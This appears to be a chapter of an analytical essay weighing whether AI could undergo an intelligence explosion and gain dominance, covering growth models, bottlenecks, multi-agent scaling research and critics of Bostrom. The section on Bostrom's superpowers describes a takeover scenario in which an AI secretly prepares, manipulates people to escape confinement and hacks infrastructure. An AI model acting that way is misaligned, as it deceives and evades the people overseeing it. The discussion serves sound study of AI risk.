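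Magnus Carlsen holds the record for the highest human chess rating, at 2,882. The strongest chess programs are rated around 3,600 on lists that rank programs against each other. The ratings are not strictly comparable, but a gap of roughly 700 points is consistent with the fact that no person now has a realistic chance against these programs. Centuries of human study had left much room for improvement, and nobody could have measured how much before machines surpassed the best human players.

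Chess, like noughts and crosses, must have a limit on how well it can be played, because perfect play exists. Strategy and persuasion probably leave more room to exceed human ability than noughts and crosses does, but nobody has a rating scale for them that would show whether they leave as much as chess.

### Bostrom's growth equation

A distant ceiling matters little if each step towards it costs far more than the last. Bostrom's 2014 book describes the pace of improvement with a simple equation:

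rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

*Optimisation power* (O) is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* (R) is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. The system's intelligence (I) grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R.

Suppose that the machine does all the work of improving itself and that its effort equals its intelligence, so that O = I. Everything then depends on R:

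- *Constant recalcitrance.* If R = 1, then dI/dt = I, and intelligence grows exponentially: I = eᵗ.
- *Recalcitrance that rises with the square of intelligence.* If R = I², then dI/dt = 1/I. The solution is I = √(1 + 2t), which never stops growing but keeps slowing down.
- *A hard ceiling.* If R = 1/(1 − I/100), recalcitrance becomes infinite as intelligence approaches 100. Growth is almost exponential at first and then levels off.

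The table starts all three machines at an intelligence of 1.

| Time | Constant recalcitrance | Recalcitrance rising with the square | Ceiling at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.3 | 60 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 4.6 | 99.6 |
| 20 | 485 million | 6.4 | 100 |

At time 1, the machine with a ceiling is almost indistinguishable from the one without, so early exponential growth is poor evidence against a ceiling.

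Bostrom's runaway model assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. If R = 1/I, then dI/dt = I² and I = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Sebastian Benthall objects in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that the model leaves out the possibility that recalcitrance rises with intelligence. If it rises in proportion, growth is only linear, and Benthall sees no intelligence explosion.

The equation could not settle which case is right even if everyone agreed on the units of intelligence.

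### Whether improvement gets harder

Bostrom used the history of computing to argue that recalcitrance, the effort needed for each unit of improvement, was falling. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while effort stays roughly constant, each unit of improvement must take less effort than the last. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, only by increasing its research effort about eighteenfold.

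Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He thinks AI researchers would have the same difficulty, because easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

He also warns against assuming that accelerating growth will continue. A model published in 1960 extended the population trend and predicted that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

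These are strong objections to Bostrom's runaway curve, but the chip example also partly supports his case. Transistor counts rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, even though each doubling became harder, because the industry kept adding researchers and money. AI companies could do something similar by adding AI researchers, although it is unclear how much waiting for experiments and computing power would slow those researchers down.

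Thorstad replies that more hardware does not mean proportionately more intelligence. Nobody would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil.

In chess and Go, whether improvement is "linear" depends on the scale. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds by ten. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 60 points. The rating then rises steadily with each doubling, but the odds rise exponentially. Ten doublings add 600 points and multiply the odds by about 32. That is much less than the thousandfold increase in computing power, so Thorstad is right that the returns are less than proportional in this example. He is wrong if he means that they are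 too small to matter, since 600 points are enough to make a contest hopelessly one-sided.

Benthall looks for the limits of one ability that nearly every plan requires, which is prediction. An ideal forecaster begins with a degree of belief in each hypothesis and revises it as data arrive. It could improve in four ways:

- *More accurate calculation*, until the calculation is perfect.
- *Faster calculation*, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
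- *Better starting beliefs*, which it cannot get by thinking alone, since any good reason to change them would have to come from data.
- *Better data*, which it can get only by interacting with the world.

Benthall concludes that a machine could not greatly improve its predictions just by rewriting its own program. This holds for a machine that gets no new hardware or data and whose program is already close to the best possible, but AI programs have been far from that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms reduced the training needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. AI companies also buy new hardware and collect new data, so the machines that worry Bostrom would get both.

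Both sides have too little evidence for their strongest claims. Chalmers relied on the example of Turing, but Thorstad points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still could not have designed a computer. On the other side, falling research productivity in medicine and farming shows that returns usually diminish, but not how fast they would for AI.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

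Cunningham and colleagues try to measure this directly. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up even if companies added no more staff or computing power. They call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*. In their model, it happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. *The return to research*: how fast algorithms improve, compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the researchers set this at 1.
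2. *The gain in research*: how much more effective research becomes with each extra point on Epoch's capability index.
3. *The gain in capability*: how many points better algorithms add. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points.

For growth to be faster than exponential, 1 × 6.5 × (gain in research) must be greater than 1, so each extra point must make research at least 15% or so more effective. If the product is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is less than 1, the feedback dies out.

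The available evidence suggests a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Sixteen gains of 9% would multiply productivity by about four, while sixteen gains of 15% would multiply it by more than nine. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high.

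This result depends heavily on uncertain numbers. The researchers assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. Changing only that number to ten gives a return to research of about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, so the estimated 9% would be enough. If research effort has also been growing faster than they assume, the threshold goes back up. Such growth is plausible because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

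Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain in research per point to be rising, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did. Two members of the team wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration might also stop soon after it starts. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. A company could make quick progress on such problems and then stall on those where AI helps less. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a similar tension, in which better AI makes research more productive but "frontier hardness" makes each advance more difficult. In this model, the feedback also depends on how long an improvement takes to reach the researchers.

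Cunningham and colleagues add that the feedback requires only the abilities that improve algorithms. AI could therefore rapidly improve at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while its judgement and other broad abilities improved much more slowly. This possibility matters for premise 4, and they consider it more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all abilities.

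### How much of "without limit" survives

Ability cannot literally rise without limit. A machine with finite mass and energy can perform only a finite number of operations per second, no machine can answer every question, and people already do some tasks as well as they can be done.

There is good evidence that machines could far surpass people in computing speed and in games such as chess, but they could not do so in long-range forecasts of chaotic systems. It is plausible that they could far surpass people in general ability, but nobody has shown that returns would stay high enough for this to happen quickly. The best recent estimate puts returns below the level at which progress would keep accelerating by itself.

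The weakest claim, that a machine could become good enough to win, is much harder to refute with diminishing returns. Thorstad allows that they may not be a serious obstacle to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Under Bostrom's equation, they slow small gains much less than large ones. A machine whose recalcitrance rises with the square of its intelligence takes over a thousand times as long to reach 100 times its starting level as a machine whose recalcitrance is constant, but only about twice as long to reach twice its starting level.

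## What more speed and more copies buy

Diminishing returns make it harder to design a better mind. Speed and copies seem to avoid that difficulty, because a developer with one working system can buy more hardware to run it faster or run more copies of it. Bostrom's examples of a sped-up Einstein and ten million copies of one good engineer both assume this. Premise 3 therefore depends on how far extra speed and copies can make up for the lack of a better mind.

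### Work that cannot be hurried

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. If a share f of the work cannot be hurried and the rest goes s times faster, the whole job goes

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times faster. Engineers call this *Amdahl's law*.

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, with 80 days of thinking and 20 days of experiments that can't be sped up. A machine that thinks 10 times faster does the thinking in 8 days and finishes in 28. A machine that thinks 1,000 times faster does the thinking in about two hours but still needs just over 20 days in total, so it finishes the project 4.98 times as fast as people would. Faster thinking alone could never make the project 5 times as fast, because the experiments would still take 20 days.

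| Share of the work that cannot be hurried | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 1,000 | None |

The law assumes that the plan stays the same. A better plan might need only 10 days of experiments, and the fast machine would then finish almost ten times sooner than people following the original plan. It could also run experiments at the same time if it had enough laboratories. Even finishing five times sooner could decide a race between two research teams.

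AI research has bottlenecks of this kind too. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 1,000 times more efficient cuts the total computing power needed by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of stall.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Copies can divide up a job, or they can all attempt the same one. Researchers call the second method *repeated sampling*. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

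1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 attempts give more than 99%. More attempts can therefore make a system that nearly always fails very likely to succeed at least once, without any improvement in the system.

Making many attempts at a problem helps only if there is a way to recognise a successful one. A computer can run a program or check a formal proof and discard the failures. Without such a check, someone has to choose from 500 answers, about five of which are right.

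A majority vote among copies can replace checking their answers only when the copies are usually right. Suppose 101 independent copies choose between two answers. If each copy is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 2%.

The formula also fails when there are problems that none of the copies can solve. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and no chance of solving any in the other half. Fifty attempts at each problem would solve 50% of the test, because more attempts don't help with the second half. Applying the formula to the model's average success rate of 10% would give 99.5%, because that treats every problem as having a 10% chance of being solved.

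Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this overlap with an *effective team size*, the number of independent agents that would provide as much information as the real team. For N agents whose answers correlate at r, it is

N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

At a correlation of 0.5 between agents, thirty agents are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and a million would be equivalent to no more than two. Thirty copies of a small language model discussed their answers to a multiple-choice test of difficult subjects, but they produced hardly more variety than one copy. The copies had nearly always agreed before the discussion began.

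On mathematics problems with open-ended answers, thirty copies that couldn't see one another's answers produced about as much variety as six independent agents would. When the copies debated, they produced less variety than two independent agents would. Teams that mixed models from different developers kept more variety. Most of the models in these experiments were far weaker than the best current ones, so the exact figures may not apply to today's best models.

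Even with independent attempts and a perfect check, the gains shrink. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, studied tasks on which each attempt gets a score and only the best one counts. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of N attempts scores roughly

average + standard deviation × √(2 ln N).

By this approximation, the best of 100 attempts is 3.0 standard deviations above the average and the best of 10,000 is 4.3 above it, so using a hundred times as many copies improves the best attempt by only 1.3 standard deviations.

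### When agents work as a team

Copies that share their work might do better than copies that work alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with small teams on six kinds of task. In one team design, the agents never communicated. In the other three, they reported to a coordinator, discussed the task among themselves, or did both. Each team had the same total number of steps as a single agent.

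| Task | Single agent's average score | Change with the best team design | Change with the worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

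The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the best financial team scored 63%, compared with 35% for the single agent. The average change across all tasks and designs was −0.3%.

The financial task can be split into parts that agents work on at the same time. One agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator combines their findings. In Minecraft, making a wall takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the supplies, which every agent could already see. The messages between agents used up steps that a single agent would have spent on the task.

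Kim and colleagues also found that using a team instead of one agent tended to stop improving results once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern holds, teamwork will add less to any given task as models improve, although better models will also take on harder tasks. The study used models from 2025 and teams of at most four agents.

Many earlier reports of successful teams compared them with a single agent that did less work. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) explains that a team with a planner, an executor and a critic calls the model two or three times as often as one agent does. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine studies with this in mind. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten one run of a single agent, the advantage disappeared when the single agent also got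 several attempts.

In one of those studies, single runs were right 67.0% of the time on average, and teams of five that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A simple vote among the same five agents before the debate would have been right 74.7% of the time, so the debate made the result worse.

The evidence is mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) finds that, for similar amounts of computing, debate beat voting by 1.3 percentage points, and a method in which models combine one another's answers in several rounds beat voting by 2.7 points. These gains are real but small compared with what a better model can add.

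Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a reason to expect discussion to help on some tasks and not others. Agents that have seen different evidence can give each other new information. If every agent has read only the same question, no message can contain new information about the answer, so discussion helps only by making the agents think longer, which a single agent could also do.

That may be why teams do well on long projects, where each agent makes its own discoveries. Wang and colleagues gave agents 12 hours for tasks such as speeding up code for graphics chips, finding ways to attack a web browser and writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. Each agent had its own workspace, and members of a team could post notes on a shared forum. On the mathematics task, the best of 100 agents working alone scored 19 out of 100, while 100 agents in ten separate teams of ten reached 55.

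Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 on four tasks. On all four, it lost to ten teams of ten by 8% to 30%, and it also scored lower than a single team of 64. This fits Derex and Boyd's finding about partly connected human groups, and it is a reason for caution about Bostrom's billion copies with pooled memories.

Coordination also takes time and money. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to communicate, and 100 agents form 4,950. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that when AI teams built web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

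In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild programs they could run but not look inside. Teams did better than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. When the lead agent waited for its workers to report, the team also took more than three times as long as a single agent.

Adding workers to explore what the original program did kept improving the result, but using more than four to write or test the new program brought no further improvement. The extra programmers split the code into more files, which the lead agent then had to fit together.

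### How many copies equal a better mind

Wang and colleagues also directly tested whether using more agents can make up for a weaker model. They compared teams of agents that used Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, with single agents that used GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two GPT agents. On eight tasks, they compared five GPT agents with as many Qwen teams as the same money would buy. The Qwen teams won on four of the tasks.

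On the mathematics task, one strong agent beat one small team. But eight small teams cost the same as five strong agents and reached a higher score, 52 to 48. The strong agent's scores varied little from run to run, so its extra attempts added little.

On a machine-learning task, a small agent gained less from extra time than from an extra copy. Doubling its time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents working together for 6 hours scored about 5 points higher than one. Thinking twice as fast has the same benefit as having twice as long to think, so this result suggests that speed alone would not have helped the small agent much.

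Cunningham and colleagues use a model to roughly estimate how gains in capability compare with extra copies in AI research. They find that a one-point gain on Epoch's capability index is as useful as having about 16% to 35% more copies. An AI system 10 points better would be as useful as 4 to 20 times as many copies of the weaker one, and a system 20 points better would be as useful as 20 to 400 times as many.

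This estimate combines results from two studies of different tasks and older models, so it could be far off. It also assumes that enough copies can always make up for lower quality, which can't be true for a problem the weaker model has no chance of solving.

### Mathematics as the best case

Mathematics is better suited to many copies of an AI working at once than almost any other field. It needs few experiments, a computer can check a formal proof, and different copies can work separately on thousands of open problems. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported new results on ten open problems. At the company's prices, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000.

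Two months later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9%. The results ranged from number theory to statistical physics, and many came with proofs that a computer can check. The average result took about three hours of computing.

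If all 4,000 attempts took that long, one copy working without a break would need about 500 days, while 4,000 copies could finish in an afternoon. No human institution could put a capable specialist on each of 4,000 open problems at once.

Running many copies let OpenAI work on many problems, but it doesn't explain the individual discoveries. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. A model with no chance of solving any of the problems would have produced nothing in 4,000 attempts. The results show what many copies of a sufficiently capable model can do, but they are weaker evidence that more copies can make up for a lack of ability.

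A 9% success rate is also useful only where someone can identify the successes. In a field where nobody could tell good results from bad, a company would have 4,000 proposals and no way of knowing which few hundred to trust.

Researchers in most sciences have to test their ideas in the world. If AI lets them propose ideas faster than they can test them, we would expect from Amdahl's law a growing backlog of untested ideas. The extra ideas may still be valuable if scientists can tell which to test first.

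### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. AI companies use both thinking, by people or machines, and computing power for experiments. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, the two inputs are *substitutes*, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are *complements*, and the scarcer one limits total output.

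The difference is large when one input grows much faster than the other. In a standard economic formula that gives thinking and experiments equal weight, multiplying the thinking by 1,000 while the experiments stay the same raises research output about 266-fold if the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is 0.5, output slightly less than doubles, exactly as in Amdahl's law when half of the work cannot be sped up.

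Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got two opposite answers:

- *Substitutes.* If the second input is computing power, the elasticity is about 2.6. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. On this reading, a flood of AI researchers could make up for limited computing power, for example by designing smaller and better experiments.
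- *Complements.* If the second input is the number of experiments at nearly the scale of the largest models, the elasticity is about −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Each such experiment became more expensive as the models grew. On this reading, extra thinking achieves almost nothing without extra large experiments.

On the first reading, an explosion in AI progress without new hardware is plausible only if good ideas don't become too hard to find. On the second, it would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

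Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of what the companies used for training. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, which weakens the second estimate most. But they also point out that if the first estimate were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely.

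Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and others in 2026, still call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much staff and computing power research teams get, to see which makes more difference. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds two further limits on what copies can do. The first is duplication, because researchers working at the same time often make the same discovery. If the rate of progress rises with the square root of research effort, for instance, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast.

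The second concerns the tasks that AI cannot yet do. Better algorithms can let the same hardware run more AI researchers, or they can let AI take over tasks that only people could do before. In this model, research needs many kinds of task that complement one another. If AI can write code but can't judge which question to ask, a million more copies would still have to wait for people to choose the questions, so one new ability could help research more than all those copies.

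### Whether faster thinking is a new kind of thinking

Davis's point that a faster machine only saves time leads to a broader objection that more speed, memory and copies don't give a machine a new kind of thought. Critics argue that a faster machine reaches conclusions sooner, but none that a slower one couldn't eventually reach. They add that an expert can explain almost anything to a patient learner, so a machine should have no ideas that are permanently beyond people. Critics may still fear such a machine, because it could make ordinary mistakes very quickly and on a huge scale.

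In principle, a person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out every step of a language model's calculations. But a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. At one operation every ten seconds, the person would need more than 60,000 years. A computer does the same kind of calculation fast enough to give an answer within a lifetime.

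Defenders also argue that minds can differ in more than speed, which Bostrom's example of chimpanzees and proofs was meant to show. If people differ from chimpanzees in kind, some machine might differ from people in the same way. A critic can reply that people crossed a threshold when they acquired language and writing, which let them break any argument into steps small enough to follow. There may be no second such threshold. Nobody knows how to test this, and if a second threshold does exist, faster hardware alone would not get a machine across it.

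The objection does identify a weakness in machines that gain only speed and copies. Such a machine keeps its original blind spots, and every copy shares them. People who found a reliable way to deceive one copy could use it against all the others until someone changed the design.

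## Whether superior thinking brings power over everything

Premise 5 is that performance far above human level would bring dominance, meaning power that nobody else can check. Thinking does not move money, soldiers or machinery by itself, so the argument needs an account of how superior thinking would lead to control of them. Many critics of this premise accept that AI will become extremely capable, but doubt that capability turns into power so easily, or that one system would end up with all of it.

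### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom compares humanity's possible future to the position of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. His 2014 book describes how an AI could gain this kind of control over humanity through six "cognitive superpowers".

| Superpower | What it involves | What it could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving AI systems | Gains in all the other skills |
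| Strategising | Planning toward distant goals | Ways to overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, or release from confinement |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Stolen money and computing power, control of infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing new technology | Weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Doing work that people pay for | Money to buy equipment and influence |

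In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI first gains the superpower of intelligence amplification, which means it becomes better than its programmers at improving AI. It improves itself until it has the other five superpowers. It then prepares in secret and acts openly only when nobody can stop it.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), an outline of the book's reasoning, includes the resulting premise that the AI has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on Earth under its control, including people. All six superpowers are cognitive, so an AI without a body or a factory would have to get its physical means from people, by persuading them, paying them or breaking into machines they own.

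Bostrom also needs a reason to think that one system would win, rather than many systems holding one another back. He discusses this in his chapter on decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for world domination. Katja Grace (2014) covers the chapter in *Superintelligence 7*. The size of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and the useful output of AI systems doubles every year, the leader has 1.4 times its rival's output. If output doubles every month, the leader has 64 times as much, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times. An ordinary lead therefore becomes decisive only if progress is extremely fast, and the best estimates of the returns to AI research do not establish that it will be.

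In one partial historical test, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Bostrom answers that an AI might lack the reasons for restraint that human leaders have. But the monopoly may never have been decisive, since the country had few bombs in those years. AI developers' leads over one another also look short at present. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic announced their refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day.

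Bostrom himself points out that people can act before a superintelligent AI exists, whereas gorillas had no say in how humans evolved. The gorilla comparison leaves out this difference.

### Power from tools and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the inference that superior thinking brings power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have almost the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that human power comes from knowledge, tools and technology, and that AI is one more tool that can add to it.

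They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, so they do not rely on a ceiling. Their case concerns two causal steps:

1. More capability gives AI systems more power.
2. More power leads to a loss of human control.

People who fear superintelligence usually think it would inevitably gain power, so they try to prevent it from using that power to do harm by giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent AI from gaining that power in the first place. A company can give an AI system access only to what its task requires, audit it before use, monitor it afterwards and install automatic cut-offs. Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), also places the limits on AI's power outside the AI systems.

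They also compare AI with people who are using AI, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. If that is right, a machine that outthinks an unaided person has not outthought its real opponents, who would be using AI too.

In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could consistently beat a program playing alone. According to Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since the much stronger program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner would add nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can hardly improve on a chess program, but they attribute this mainly to speed and expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published on LessWrong, uses the history of chess to suggest that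 their argument may become less convincing over time.

The comparison also assumes that the AI systems helping people are reliably on their side. If people need AI to keep up with other AI systems, their safety depends on whether the systems they rely on follow instructions, which again raises the problem of AI goals.

Grace raises the more basic question of whether intelligence is an overwhelming advantage. According to the argument, a large enough lead in thinking eventually outweighs a lead in anything else. But people start with nearly all the money, land, weapons and legal authority, and they have long experience of deciding whom to trust. Chess gives both sides equal pieces, so it cannot show how much extra skill would make up for such a head start.

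A defender can reply that an agent without resources can get them from others, as a fraudster with no money can acquire a great deal from people who have it. This is a good reply, but it makes premise 5 depend on particular skills, such as deception and trading, rather than on intelligence in general.

### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubts that a single system would hold the power. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each do a particular kind of task, in place of the one mind pursuing one goal that writers on superintelligence had typically imagined. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, summarizes each service as delivering a bounded result, with bounded resources,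 in bounded time. A bridge-design service, for example, would produce a design within its limits on time and resources and then stop. It could be far better at design than any engineer without having any further plans for the bridge or for anything else.

Drexler's collection of AI services can still improve very fast. His slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, treat research and development as a set of tasks that AI can automate one by one. Once AI can do the tasks in AI research, it helps to improve itself. This resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that no single machine rewrites itself. When people need a new skill, they use one set of services to develop another. The collection as a whole would then be generally intelligent, even though no single service was.

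Most of the argument could then be true of the collection of services as a whole, even if premise 5 were false of every system in it. Whoever directed the services would hold the power.

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality quite well, even though language models were unlike anything he had expected. The evidence since then is mixed. One language model now does the work of many of the specialised services in his model, but developers still mostly give it bounded tasks, and a company can run thousands of separate copies on unrelated jobs.

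Nothing in the framework prevents someone from building an open-ended agent, and there are reasons to want one. An investor, for example, might pay more for a system that looks for profitable things to do than for one that waits for instructions. Drexler's argument shows that powerful AI does not have to be a single agent with its own long-term goal, but it is a much weaker reason to expect that nobody will build such an agent.

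### Long plans in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman, also computer scientists, assume for the sake of argument that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. They ask whether it would beat people who use AI systems with only short-term goals.

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits, as with a piece of software or a chess game. Running a country is a long-term goal, because the strategy may take years and involve millions of people, and nobody can assess it with confidence until it has been tried. An AI takeover would also be long-term, and they argue that it could succeed only if AI systems with long-term goals were much more powerful in several key fields than systems without them.

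Barak and Edelman compare two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, while AI runs the other entirely. The human can ask an adviser to explain how a decision would increase sales or market share. The AI executive might have a strategy that makes sense only as a whole, like a chess sacrifice justified by a huge tree of possible moves. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would help much, because chaos makes the distant branches of the tree unpredictable. They expect AI to outperform humans by far more in engineering than in executive work.

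Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from the Swedish army. Male doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above, although they earned three times as much. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman argue, companies would choose executives from the top 0.1%, who score about three standard deviations above average.

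The same figures also contain some evidence for the other side, because scores rose with company size. Heads of the smallest companies in the data scored about 0.4 standard deviations above average, and heads of medium-sized ones about 0.6. The data also cover only the human range, and companies choose leaders for many qualities besides test scores. The figures therefore can't be used to predict how a system would do if it had those other qualities and processed information a thousand times faster.

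Barak and Edelman's point about training is stronger. Suppose an AI learns by trying a series of actions and gets a reward only at the end. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the AI will complete a 100-action plan 37% of the time, but a 1,000-action plan only about once in 23,000 attempts. A program can restart a game millions of times, but developers can't repeat a decade of politics to train an AI. They can give earlier feedback by rewarding progress along the way, and AI agents have improved quickly at tasks that take people several hours, but those tasks are still far shorter than a plan lasting years.

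A commenter on the essay answered that an AI would need only one long-range strategy that worked, so critics would have to show that no such strategy exists. That puts too much of the burden on the critics, because an AI would have to recognise the winning strategy among many plausible failures, and unpredictability makes that difficult.

A takeover could also consist of short tasks with results that someone can check, such as breaking into a computer, designing a machine or earning money. Of Bostrom's six superpowers, Barak and Edelman expect AI to become very good at hacking, research and economic work, and perhaps at improving other AI. They are sceptical only about the other two, strategising and social manipulation, which are closely related to the two skills for which Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction.

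### Forecasting

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly people working in teams with simple automated tools. They argued that human forecasters are already close to the best possible accuracy because so much of what happens is random.

Early results favoured the best human forecasters. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models seemed to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. Metaculus also compared a team of its best human forecasters with a team of the best AI systems in four successive quarters, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the human team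 finished ahead every time. In the last comparison, from the second quarter of 2025, the AI team was about 20 points behind (95% confidence interval 11 to 29).

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores forecasts by their squared error. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the error is 0.3 and the score is 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports that in October 2025, after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101. These scores correspond roughly to always giving the correct outcome a 72% and a 68% chance, respectively.

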